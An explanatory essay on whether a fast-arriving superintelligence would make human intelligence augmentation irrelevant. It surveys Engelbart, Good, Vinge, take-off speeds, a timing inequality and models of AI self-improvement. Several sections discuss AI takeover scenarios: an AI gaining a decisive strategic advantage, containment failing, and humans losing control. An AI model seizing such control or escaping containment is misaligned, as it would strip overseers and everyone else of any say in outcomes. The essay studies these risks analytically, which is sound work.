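# Would a fast-arriving superintelligence make the gradual augmentation of human intelligence irrelevant?

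## Two routes to greater intelligence

Augmentation, also called intelligence amplification, uses tools, networks, brain implants or biology to increase what people can think and do. Artificial intelligence (AI) research instead builds machines that do the thinking. Its most ambitious goal is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Both ideas took their modern form in the early 1960s, and engineers have worked on both ever since, sometimes competing for the same money and talent. If superintelligence came quickly, it might determine how the future goes before augmentation had made people much more capable, and in that sense make augmentation irrelevant.

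### Engelbart's programme

Early computers mostly ran batches of calculations, with nobody at a keyboard waiting for a reply. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report written at the Stanford Research Institute for the US Air Force, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed giving a working person a display screen and a computer that responded from minute to minute. His example is an architect designing a building on a steep hillside. The architect marks out an excavation and the screen redraws the slope. He enters walls and floors, looks at the structure from the roadway above, and learns from the computer that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He can then hand over a tape containing both the design and the reasoning behind it, which a builder or client can explore and annotate.

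Engelbart used "augmenting intellect" to mean increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for the purpose at hand, and solve it. He did not mean improving the brain. In his account, adults in modern societies are already greatly augmented by artifacts, language, methods of working, and the training needed to use the other three. The greater intelligence belongs to the whole system of the person and these aids. Nielsen (2015), in notes on the report for a discussion group, gives the example of multiplying 427 by 784. Few people can do this in their heads, but almost anyone who went to school can do it with pencil and paper, even though these tools can't do arithmetic on their own.

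Engelbart expected small changes in tools to have large effects because complicated mental work is built from simpler steps. Improving one simple step can therefore make more ambitious work worth attempting. He imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts with the sweep of a stylus. Redrafting would be easy, so the writer could put down thoughts in any order and sort them later. Easier redrafting would also make it practical to keep more elaborate files, which would support more elaborate arguments.

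Engelbart also planned for each advance to speed up the next. A group of four to six people would build tools for computer programming, then use them in their own research to build better tools faster. He chose programmers partly because it is easy to judge whether a program works. This loop resembles the one that AI theorists describe, except that it includes people. The economist Robin Hanson later cited it when asking why other self-improving tools had not led to runaway improvement. Engelbart had the idea in 1951, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, and he showed a working system to the public in 1968.

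### Good's machine that designs machines

While Engelbart was writing, the British mathematician I. J. Good was giving the talks that became the classic statement of the other route. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

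Good's definition guarantees only the first step of this loop, in which a machine that outdoes every human designer produces a better design than a human could. How long the improvements continue and how quickly they come depend on how hard each one is to find, and Good gave no rate. The closest he came was to guess that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

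Good favoured building such a machine early, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on it. He half-jokingly valued the machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that the value might be positive or negative, since the machine might make the human race redundant.

Good saw augmentation as a temporary stage. Until an ultraintelligent machine exists, he wrote, the best intellectual feats may come from people and computers in very close partnership. A chess player, for example, might supply the imagination and leave routine calculation to the computer. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had taken a similar position in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future, but expected a "fairly long interim" of joint work before that. The idea that augmentation is a stage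 on the way to something else is therefore as old as the field. Engelbart, by contrast, expected the tools to keep improving indefinitely. He saw no reason to wait for a theory of the mind before starting, whereas Good thought the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

### Vinge's comparison

Three decades later, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge described both routes at a NASA symposium. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear: computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, large networks might do so together with their users, the link between a computer and its user might become so close that the user counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the natural human intellect. Only the first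 leaves people out. Vinge observed that people who speak of superhuman intelligence usually have an AI project in mind. He called the contrasting approach intelligence amplification, or IA, an older phrase that Engelbart credited to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived by either route before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than building AI, because evolution has already given people the abilities that are hardest to develop, such as seeing, speaking, planning and learning. Amplification can build on these abilities, whereas an AI researcher must first find out what human minds are and then build a machine that can do everything they do. Amplification was also already under way, though mostly not under that name. He thought a person with a doctorate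 and a good workstation could get a top score on any written intelligence test of the day.

The weak point is the assumption that AI researchers must understand the mind before they can match it. In the 1960s, Good suggested that an artificial neural network, given suitable settings and connected to the world, could learn from reward and correction much as a child does, so its makers would not need a detailed theory of meaning. AI has since gone largely in that direction. Developers train very large networks on human writing and other data, and only partly understand how the trained networks work. Vinge's premise that humans come with the hard problems already solved still holds, but machines have learned much of the solution from what people wrote down.

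Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was clearly the safer route, since people would at least take part in whatever came next, but he could not. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He also argued that millions of years of evolution have disposed humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be more benign than an amplified human one. He was sure only that the proposals for amplification deserved consideration and might give people more options. His comparison is conjecture, because evolutionary history alone does not determine whether a machine would be kind or an amplified person cruel. His remark about an elite does show that much depends on how many people augmentation reaches.

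### Kinds of augmentation, and what "distributed" means

The methods that Engelbart, Vinge and later writers discuss fall into four kinds.

Tools and interfaces change what a person works with. Scrivener, a program for writers, keeps research notes separate from draft text. Nielsen suspects that much of its popularity comes from this separation, which a disciplined writer could maintain by hand but most writers do not.

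Networks and organisations change how people think together. Vinge wanted software for teams that would serve as new rules of order. It would keep meetings on topic, draw on each member's expertise without ego conflicts, and give everyone access to shared databases.

Brain-computer interfaces carry signals directly between the nervous system and a machine. Vinge thought that even a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. He expected a high-bandwidth link to be far harder to build, because surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely and scientists would have to know the fine wiring of the brain region involved.

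Biological augmentation changes the brain itself, through nutrition, drugs or genes. One example is reprogenetics, technology that lets parents select or alter their future children's genes. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation might pick the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence, based on its genes.

Any of the four can reach many people or few. Writers who hope for "distributed" augmentation may mean that the gains go to most of humanity rather than to something like Vinge's elite, or that the improvement happens in thousands of places at once rather than in a single laboratory. Either can easily happen without the other. Mathematicians in many countries built up modern notation piece by piece, but for centuries only a small educated class could use it. A company that runs one online assistant for hundreds of millions of people spreads the benefit widely, but only the company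 can improve the assistant or withdraw it.

Engelbart planned a central research group that would improve its own methods and send a succession of systems out to working people. Each system would also include a toolmaker's kit, which users could use to extend the system to fit their own problems and habits, so some of the improvement would happen outside the laboratory. Fully distributed augmentation has many beneficiaries and many developers, with no single owner or controller. Vinge's best example was the Internet. He thought people vastly underestimated it, and he took the anarchy of its growth as evidence of its potential.

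### Outsourcing thought and transforming it

A computer can add to someone's abilities without changing how that person thinks. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017), an essay in the machine-learning journal *Distill*, calls this outsourcing and distinguishes it from transformation. In outsourcing, a person asks the machine for an answer, such as the best move in a Go position or the temperature in Tokyo in five days, and takes it. In transformation, the machine supplies new objects and operations that the user absorbs and then thinks with. The essay's historical model for transformation is Descartes, who in 1637 showed how to express geometry in algebra and so gave mathematicians thoughts they could not have had before. An everyday example is a Photoshop user who thinks of applying the clone stamp to a certain layer.

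Their main demonstration is a tool for designing fonts. James Wexler trained a neural network on more than 50,000 fonts from the web. Describing a letter on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers, but the network can draw it from only 40, called latent variables. To make a font bolder, the tool averages the latent variables of some bold fonts and subtracts the average for some ordinary ones. The difference is a "bolding vector" *b*. If *z* stands for the latent variables of the font on the screen, the bolder version is roughly *z* + *kb*, where the user sets *k*, the amount of boldness. The method works for other qualities too. To make a slider for serifs, the user drags five to ten fonts with serifs into one box and as many without into another, and the tool computes the vector.

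When the font tool makes a capital A bolder, it lowers the bar and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. This keeps the letter legible by preserving the small triangle inside it, which would soon fill up if the program simply thickened the outline. Professional designers make the same adjustments. The network learned this rule from examples; nobody programmed it in. An amateur who plays with the tool sees the rule applied repeatedly and, Carter and Nielsen argue, can come to think in terms of it.

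Carter and Nielsen acknowledged that their font tool was rough. Edges frayed at high boldness, and many fonts lost the tail of the capital Q. Their evidence that such tools change thinking consists of demonstrations and historical parallels, not a trial that compared users before and after. Still, the distinction between outsourcing and transformation matters as machines improve. Outsourcing becomes more powerful and requires less of the person, while transformation gives the person lasting new ways of thinking. The same network could serve either purpose, since a user could simply order a finished bold font and learn nothing. Carter and Nielsen thought transformation worth pursuing for its own sake, even if machines came to exceed people at most cognitive tasks. They also imagined, as an "extremely speculative" prospect, that people with better ways of thinking might speed up the development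 of AI, which would then help to invent still better ways of thinking.

### Take-off

Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It could take the form of Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by how long they last. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a fast take-off lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate take-off likely but did not rule out a slow one.

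Many writers now use "fast" more loosely, for a take-off of a year or two, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Two people who expect a take-off of the same length can therefore disagree about whether it is fast, and a claim about "fast take-off" is hard to interpret unless its author gives a length of time.

Forecasts also differ in where they start measuring take-off. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, starts from a superhuman AI researcher, a system already beyond human level in the field that matters most for further progress. Tom Davidson, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, starts much earlier, from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and measures to the point where it could automate all of them.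 Davidson's take-off ends about where Bostrom's begins. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's best guess for the remaining stretch, from human-level AI to superintelligence, was less than a year, unless people chose to go slower.

Davidson also distinguishes a take-off in what AI systems can do from a take-off in impact, which is how fast they change some part of the world. Impact depends far more on people's decisions to deploy the systems and on bottlenecks outside the computer. A system in a laboratory might surpass every human mind well before hospitals, courts or armies worked any differently.

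## The argument that augmentation would not matter

Augmentation could work as well as its supporters hope and still make no difference if superintelligence came too soon. The argument that this would happen has four premises:

1. Early arrival: AI reaches and passes human level before augmentation has achieved much.
2. Widening gap: from then on, AI improves too fast for augmented people to catch up.
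3. Control: the most capable system settles what happens to everybody.
4. Outcome only: augmentation matters only through its effect on what happens.

People who accept all four conclude that augmentation is irrelevant, which can mean three different things. It can mean that augmented people could not compete with the AI, because it would outperform them at anything they tried. It can mean that nothing they did, before or after the AI arrived, would change its effect on the world. Or it can mean that they would have nothing left worth gaining, so that a sharper mind would be no use even to its owner. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, the organiser of a chess tournament may have no hope of winning it, but she still chooses the rules and the players, and she may enjoy the game.

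### Which premise supports which claim

Rejecting a premise does not prove that augmentation matters. It only removes the support for some of the claims.

| If this premise is false | Could not compete | Could not influence the outcome | Nothing left worth gaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | Stands | Loses support | Loses support |
| Widening gap | Loses support | Loses support | Loses support |
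| Control | Stands | Loses support | Loses support |
| Outcome only | Stands | Stands | Loses support |

If augmentation comes first and the designers of the earliest human-level AI are much more capable than today's engineers, they will have influenced what the AI is like, even if it surpasses them within a few years and they cannot compete with it. If AI arrives early but the gap grows slowly, augmented people might keep pace for a while and could then step in if something went wrong. If no system has control, laws, property or rival systems may leave people some say in events even if AI outclasses everyone at every task. Rejecting the outcome-only premise allows that people may want better minds for reasons unconnected with the fate of the world, though it does not affect power.

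The claim about competing therefore depends almost entirely on the widening gap. The claim that nothing would be worth gaining is by far the hardest to defend because it needs all four premises, although it is the most natural reading of "irrelevant".

The premises also depend on one another. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a premise-by-premise reply to Bostrom's book, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage mainly because take-off would be very rapid. Such an advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against everyone else combined. Someone who doubts that the gap would widen quickly therefore has less reason to accept the control premise, though a leader that pulled ahead slowly could still gain control eventually.

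The widening gap is also ambiguous. A system might outclass every augmented individual long before it outclassed all of them working together with their institutions and their own AI tools. The gap supports the control premise only if it is between the AI and all of these combined.

### Competing with a machine

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom recommended enhancing people's biological cognition, for example through genetic engineering, but argued that this would not enable them "to keep up with the machines". His reason was that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex, however enhanced. He expected enhancement to cause machines to overtake people sooner, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, but he still thought it better for more competent people to oversee the change.

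The reasons for expecting such high limits are mostly physical. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom's book, which points out that engineers could give a machine millions of extra sensors, or hardware that rearranges itself to suit the task, whereas much of the brain's architecture is fixed from birth or changes only slowly. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), adds that the laws of physics allow minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences.

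These claims are about upper limits, and a high limit is not evidence of how soon a machine will get near it. Bostrom's passage gives good grounds for thinking that enhanced biological brains would lose in the long run, but none for thinking that this would happen within ten years. In the same article, Bostrom wrote that he had no strong opinion about when human-level machines would arrive. The argument for the widening gap also needs a rate of improvement.

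Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that superintelligence would arrive before any augmented humans who could match it. In their book, they contend that superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone. In the book's supplement, they answer no to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* and compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford's Model T went on sale. They grant that a cyborg horse could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car, but argue that nobody would have managed to build such a horse before the racing car, or at around the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years on the first mass-market car.

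Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is brain-computer interfaces. Screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain, and the eye is good at taking in words, so an implant that merely put the same data in the head would gain little. To load a skill faster than a person could learn it, the device would have to connect correctly with that person's thoughts, beliefs and existing skills, and scientists are still far from knowing how the brain encodes any of these. Keyboards and steering wheels are similarly hard to improve on for output. Even if all this worked, Yudkowsky and Soares write, a person running ten computers by thought would face an AI doing the same thing ten thousand times faster on a million computers. They also worry that a partial understanding of the brain's code might help AI researchers before biologists could complete it.

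The horse analogy is persuasive about which invention comes first. Car designers could ignore hearts, lungs and tendons, but the builders of a cyborg horse would have had to keep the animal alive while changing how it moved. Surgeons who want to improve a brain must also keep the patient alive, whereas AI developers can discard a failed model and train another. Because cars did not design better cars, the analogy may even understate how fast AI's lead would grow once AI did AI research.

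The example is still a single case, picked by people who knew how it ended. Unlike a race, thinking has more than one measure of success, and people might stay useful at some kinds of thinking well after they had fallen behind at others.

The analogy with horses is a poor guide to influence, because people design AI, finance it and decide where it can be used, and horses did none of this for cars. Augmented people could therefore matter even if they never kept up with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They call trying to keep up with AI "doomed", but say that humanity should be augmenting humans anyway, because smarter people might help to find a way out.

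### What would still be worth having

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen argue that transforming how people think is worth pursuing for its own sake. They point out that people still learn chess and Go, even though machines have beaten the best human players at both. They also say that much of the benefit of storytelling comes from making the story and from the relationships people form while doing so. On their view, the premise that only outcomes matter is false, because a person can benefit from a better way of thinking without winning anything by it.

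This reply works only if people survive the arrival of superintelligence with enough freedom to play chess and tell stories. But some benefits of augmentation come before then. A stroke patient who can type through an implant this year has gained something, whatever happens in 2040. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say modest enhancement seems to be "a net-positive technology on its own terms". They and Bostrom dismiss the hope that augmented people could compete with a superintelligence, but don't claim that augmented people would gain nothing worthwhile.

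### Influencing the result

Whether augmented people could influence the result depends on when they would get a chance to act. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) mapped the points at which anyone could act. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers have long used to study nuclear power plants. It shows the disaster at the top and, below it, the events that would combine to cause it, joined by logical ANDs and ORs.

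In this tree a catastrophe requires six conditions together, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. AI must be able to become superintelligent by improving itself, and somebody must build a "seed AI", the system that starts the process. Containment must fail, meaning that the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage despite any measures against it. People must fail to make its goals safe, the AI must fail to make them safe itself, and it must not be deterred from acting on them.

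Barrett and Baum's tree includes human enhancement as a way to limit take-off, which is part of containment. They classify take-offs by whether people can intervene, without specifying durations. A soft take-off is slow enough to permit significant human intervention, and a hard one leaves no opportunity for it. They show enhancement as a possible way to limit three forms of soft take-off, in which the AI gradually acquires more hardware, faster hardware or better software. They suggest it might work best against faster hardware, because enhanced people could control access to the equipment needed to produce it. They do not link enhancement to hard take-off, which "would by definition occur too quickly for even enhanced humans to keep up".

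That last statement is true because of how they define "hard", so it gives no reason to expect a hard take-off. Under their definition, whether a take-off is hard also depends on who is trying to intervene. Six months of rapid progress might be far too short for a government committee but long enough for a team of enhanced engineers with good monitoring tools, so it would be a hard take-off only if the engineers were absent. Barrett and Baum could not say how much enhancement would reduce the risk, because they assigned no probabilities to the events in their tree and treated each as either happening or not.

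Augmentation could still matter in the period before a hard take-off. Barrett and Baum note that if take-off is likely to be hard, it becomes especially important to design the seed AI well, because nobody will be able to adjust it afterwards. Enhanced people could do some of that design work if any existed by then. But Barrett and Baum also warn that the technology for enhancement might come later than the seed AI, and that enhanced people might themselves build an unsafe one.

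A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, an early 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, made the same distinction between competing and influencing. The post argues that people can have a good outcome only if they become superintelligent too, probably through brain-computer interfaces, before they lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. The commenter replied that the enhancements on offer would keep people level with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. Any benefit, the commenter wrote, would have to come mainly from better early decisions, such as aligning the first AGI, which means getting it to pursue what people want.

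Yudkowsky and Soares also place their hopes in alignment, which they think is a solvable problem. But they think today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right, much as alchemists kept believing they were close to making gold. People one or two steps smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves. This is conjecture, since no such people exist, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it is "very uncertain" whether such a plan would work.

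Yudkowsky and Soares do not believe augmentation could work during a race to build superintelligence, because a large number of augmented researchers would need many years, perhaps decades. Governments would first have to stop AI development. The blog essay *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) likewise reports that Yudkowsky's proposal assumes somebody has already delayed AGI for a time. Yudkowsky and Soares think augmented people could never compete with a superintelligence. They think such people might influence the result, but only if AI companies stopped. Because of that possibility, their page *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* invites biotech researchers, founders, investors and policymakers to get in touch.

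### The timing condition

A simple inequality captures what these writers say about timing. The lead time *L* is the number of years until an augmentation method works. The maturing time *D* is the number of further years until the people who use it are contributing. The deadline *T* is the number of years from now until superintelligence settles the outcome. A method can influence the outcome only if

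*L* + *D* < *T*.

*T* need not end at the first human-level AI. *We have to Upgrade* put AGI three to four years away and loss of control two to three years after that, or about six years in all. It roughly estimated that upgrading people would take fifteen years. *L* + *D* is therefore 15 and *T* is 6, so the upgrade comes nine years too late. In a hard take-off, nobody can intervene after the seed AI starts to improve itself, so *T*, as the time left for human influence, ends at that point.

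Three invented cases show how the condition works. The first number for each is *L* and the second is *D*.

- A software tool is usable next year, and people need another year to get good at it (1 + 1 = 2).
- An implant for adults is ten years off, and patients need two years to recover and learn to use it (10 + 2 = 12).
- After five years of research, parents start to have children with genes chosen for higher intelligence, and the children need 25 years to grow up and train (5 + 25 = 30).

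A reader of *New cause area*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum for work on human intelligence amplification, objected that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. The 25 years are at the upper end of that range.

| Method | *L* + *D* | *T* = 3 | *T* = 15 | *T* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tool | 2 | In time, 1 year to spare | In time, 13 years to spare | In time, 38 years to spare |
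| Adult implant | 12 | 9 years late | In time, 3 years to spare | In time, 28 years to spare |
| Enhanced children | 30 | 27 years late | 15 years late | In time, 10 years to spare |

With a deadline of three years, only the tool can make a difference. With fifteen years, the implant is barely in time, and with forty, all three methods are. The genetic method works five years sooner than the implant, but its users start contributing eighteen years later. We therefore can't infer much about whether a method will be in time from news that it works.

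A method must arrive in time to matter, but arriving in time is not enough. The inequality doesn't account for how much a method raises anyone's ability, and the software tool may pass every test in the table because it depends so little on biology and changes people so little. The inequality also leaves out how long augmented people would need to do the work. If they needed ten years to make AI safe, an implant that was ready three years before the deadline would be too late, and the children would have no time to spare even with a deadline of forty years.

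*T* also depends on augmentation. If Bostrom is right that smarter people would speed up computer science, some methods of augmentation would shorten *T*. Suppose that the implant's first users are at work in year 12 and *T* is 15. If some of them join AI companies and save those companies a year, the other users have two years left instead of three.

People can also push the deadline back. A year's delay in *T* helps a given method exactly as much as a year saved on *L* or *D*, so the practical question is which is easier to achieve. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* had left a neuroscience doctorate aimed at enhancement for AI safety as he came to expect AGI sooner. He judged that the same effort would do more to delay AGI than to speed up enhancement research.

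### When nobody knows the deadline

The table treats *T* as known, but people can only assign probabilities to it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reprogenetics, does this in *FAQ* (2026), a reply to the objection that AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to help. He concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that could improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation, so for him the arrival of AGI and the deadline nearly coincide.

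In reply, he assumes that AGI has a constant chance *h* of arriving in each year that begins without it, so the chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If augmentation would make the world safe in year 50, and extra effort could bring this forward to year 40, the benefit is the chance that AGI would otherwise have arrived between those years. At 5% a year, that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about five percentage points of risk. At 10% a year, when AGI is as likely as not to arrive within seven years, the benefit is still about one point. *New cause area* gives a similar figure and argues that even a single point is a substantial reduction in the risk of human extinction.

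The same formula gives the chance that each invented method would be in time:

| Method | 5% risk each year | 10% risk each year |
|---|---|---|
| Software tool (2 years) | 90% | 81% |
| Adult implant (12 years) | 54% | 28% |
| Enhanced children (30 years) | 21% | 4% |

A slow method therefore has some value even to someone who thinks it will probably be too late. But Benson-Tilsen's percentage points are generous, because they are based on the assumptions that augmentation is certain to make the world safe in the stated year and that AGI will cause a catastrophe if it arrives before then. If augmented people had only a one-in-five chance of making the world safe, the five points would shrink to one and the one point to 0.2.

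The assumption of a constant yearly risk also matters, because it always leaves some chance that AGI arrives very late. At 10% a year, there is a 79% chance of AGI within 15 years, but also a 4% chance of none within 30. The enhanced children have influence only in that 4% of cases. Someone who was sure that AGI would arrive within 15 years would expect them to have no influence, and Benson-Tilsen spends part of his reply arguing that nobody has good grounds for such confidence.

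## How fast AI could improve itself

Assuming a constant yearly risk of AGI makes the sums easy, but it ignores how AI gets better. The rate of improvement determines how long augmented people could compete with AI. It also affects the deadline *T*, which comes sooner if AI takes over the work of improving AI.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as a ratio:

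rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, which is high when a lot of good work yields little. While people do the designing, optimisation power grows only as fast as the field attracts talent and money. Once a system does most of its own design work, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves by the same amount each year, and there is no intelligence explosion.

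Bostrom expected high recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, on most of the routes that run through people. Better nutrition helps malnourished children a great deal but does little for children who already eat well. Firms and governments already put enormous effort into working better, and he guessed that this raised humanity's collective ability by a couple of percent a year at most. Because people run organisations at human speed, he did not expect even radical reform to produce anything faster than a slow take-off, which he defined as lasting decades or centuries.

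He gave several reasons why machines might be easier to improve. Researchers might be missing only one key insight. A program that learned to read could soon absorb much of what people have written. Its owners might find that they already had far more hardware than it needed, and could run it faster or in many copies at once. He also thought that people exaggerate the distance between a dull person and a genius, because they seldom compare either with a mouse. An AI that reached the level of a dull person might soon reach that of a genius.

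Developers have since used up part of this reserve of data and computing power. They trained language models on much of the internet long before those models could do most human work, and the leading companies already fully use the chips they can get. Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance (that AI would be easy to improve) now depends more on how well AI does research than on unused data and chips.

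We can't predict anything from the ratio without numbers, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, supplies some for optimisation power. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models has been growing about 2.5 times a year, so the number of copies developers can run grows about 25 times a year. If these trends continued until AI did as much research as all human researchers together, total research effort would grow about 13 times over the following year. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard 25 as an underestimate, since developers could also make each copy smarter.

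Thirteen times the effort need not bring thirteen times the progress, however, because the easiest discoveries may already be gone.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, replace recalcitrance with a quantity, *r*, that researchers can try to estimate. Their model concerns software efficiency, meaning how much a fixed set of chips can accomplish. Efficiency doubles when, for example, a better algorithm lets developers run an equally good model with half the computation. *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

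To find out what software alone could do, the model holds the stock of chips fixed and has AI do all the research. Doubling efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before. But each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who get through the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

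The last column of this table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, would take if the first takes four months.

| *r* | New work, relative to the last doubling | Time, relative to the last doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 (accelerating) | 13 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (constant) | 40 months |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 (slowing) | 341 years |

With *r* = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would take less than 14 months in total. Taken literally, this means efficiency would become infinite in the second year. Real software has limits, so *r* must eventually fall, and the practical question is how many doublings happen before it does.

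Over ten doublings, the pace of progress changes gradually as *r* crosses 1, though people often treat that value as the line between an explosion and a fizzle. Ten doublings take about 31 months with *r* = 1.1 and about 58 months with *r* = 0.9. Either would be far quicker than training a generation of scientists. A low *r* rules out an explosion from software alone, but it does not stop progress when the supply of chips is growing. If *r* is 0.5 and computing power doubles every year, software efficiency eventually doubles every year too.

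### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can yet observe AI doing all of AI research, so estimates come from the history of human research on software. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, compared the effort that went into several kinds of program with the gains in efficiency. They estimated *r* to be somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. Most of their other estimates, including one for computer vision, were above 1, but the error ranges also included values below 1.

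Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At 0.4, each takes almost three times as long as the last. They ran their model many times with different values, letting *r* decline as software approached its limits. They estimated that once AI could fully automate AI research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress, at the recent pace, within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time.

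Those odds depend heavily on a range chosen partly by judgement. The historical data are also flawed, because the number of researchers and the supply of chips for their experiments grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If much of the progress came from the extra chips, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the estimates imply.

### Whether experiments would run short of chips

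A million AI researchers sharing a fixed set of chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. How much this would slow them depends on how well thinking can replace computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for scarce chips, but if it is close to zero, adding more of either does little without more of the other.

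Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from about a decade of data on four leading AI companies. Their basic analysis gave about 2.6, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the same data gave roughly zero, which would prevent one. The dispute therefore depends on whether an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one.

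Davidson has argued that small experiments often suffice. The largest training runs have grown faster than companies' total computing power, so companies can run fewer full-scale experiments than they once could, yet algorithms have kept improving. AI researchers could also make better use of each experiment by writing cleaner code, stopping hopeless runs early and predicting some results without running anything. More efficient software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

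These are good reasons to expect that a shortage of chips won't prevent the first few doublings, but they are less convincing for the tenth. Cleaner code and early stopping remove waste, and once little waste remains, the number of experiments starts to matter again. A compute bottleneck may therefore end a software explosion early without preventing it from starting.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

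In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI systems would improve themselves at an accelerating rate for long enough to become far more intelligent than any person. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and finds Bostrom's remarks on recalcitrance too thin to provide it.

One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years or so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

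That example is weaker than it looks, because *r* already reflects the growing difficulty. An 18-fold rise in researchers is a little over four doublings, and over the same roughly four decades the number of transistors doubled about twenty times. This implies an *r* of almost 5 for chip density. Even though ideas became much harder to find, the returns would have been high enough for acceleration if the chips had been doing the research. Software may behave differently, but progress would not necessarily slow just because each advance takes more work than the last.

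Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting. This is partly due to the choice of scale. Each equal step in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. But the objection does expose a gap in the *r* model, which measures efficiency rather than intelligence. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would let a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same quality, yet it might make each of them only somewhat better, and a large group of competent researchers is not obviously a superintelligence.

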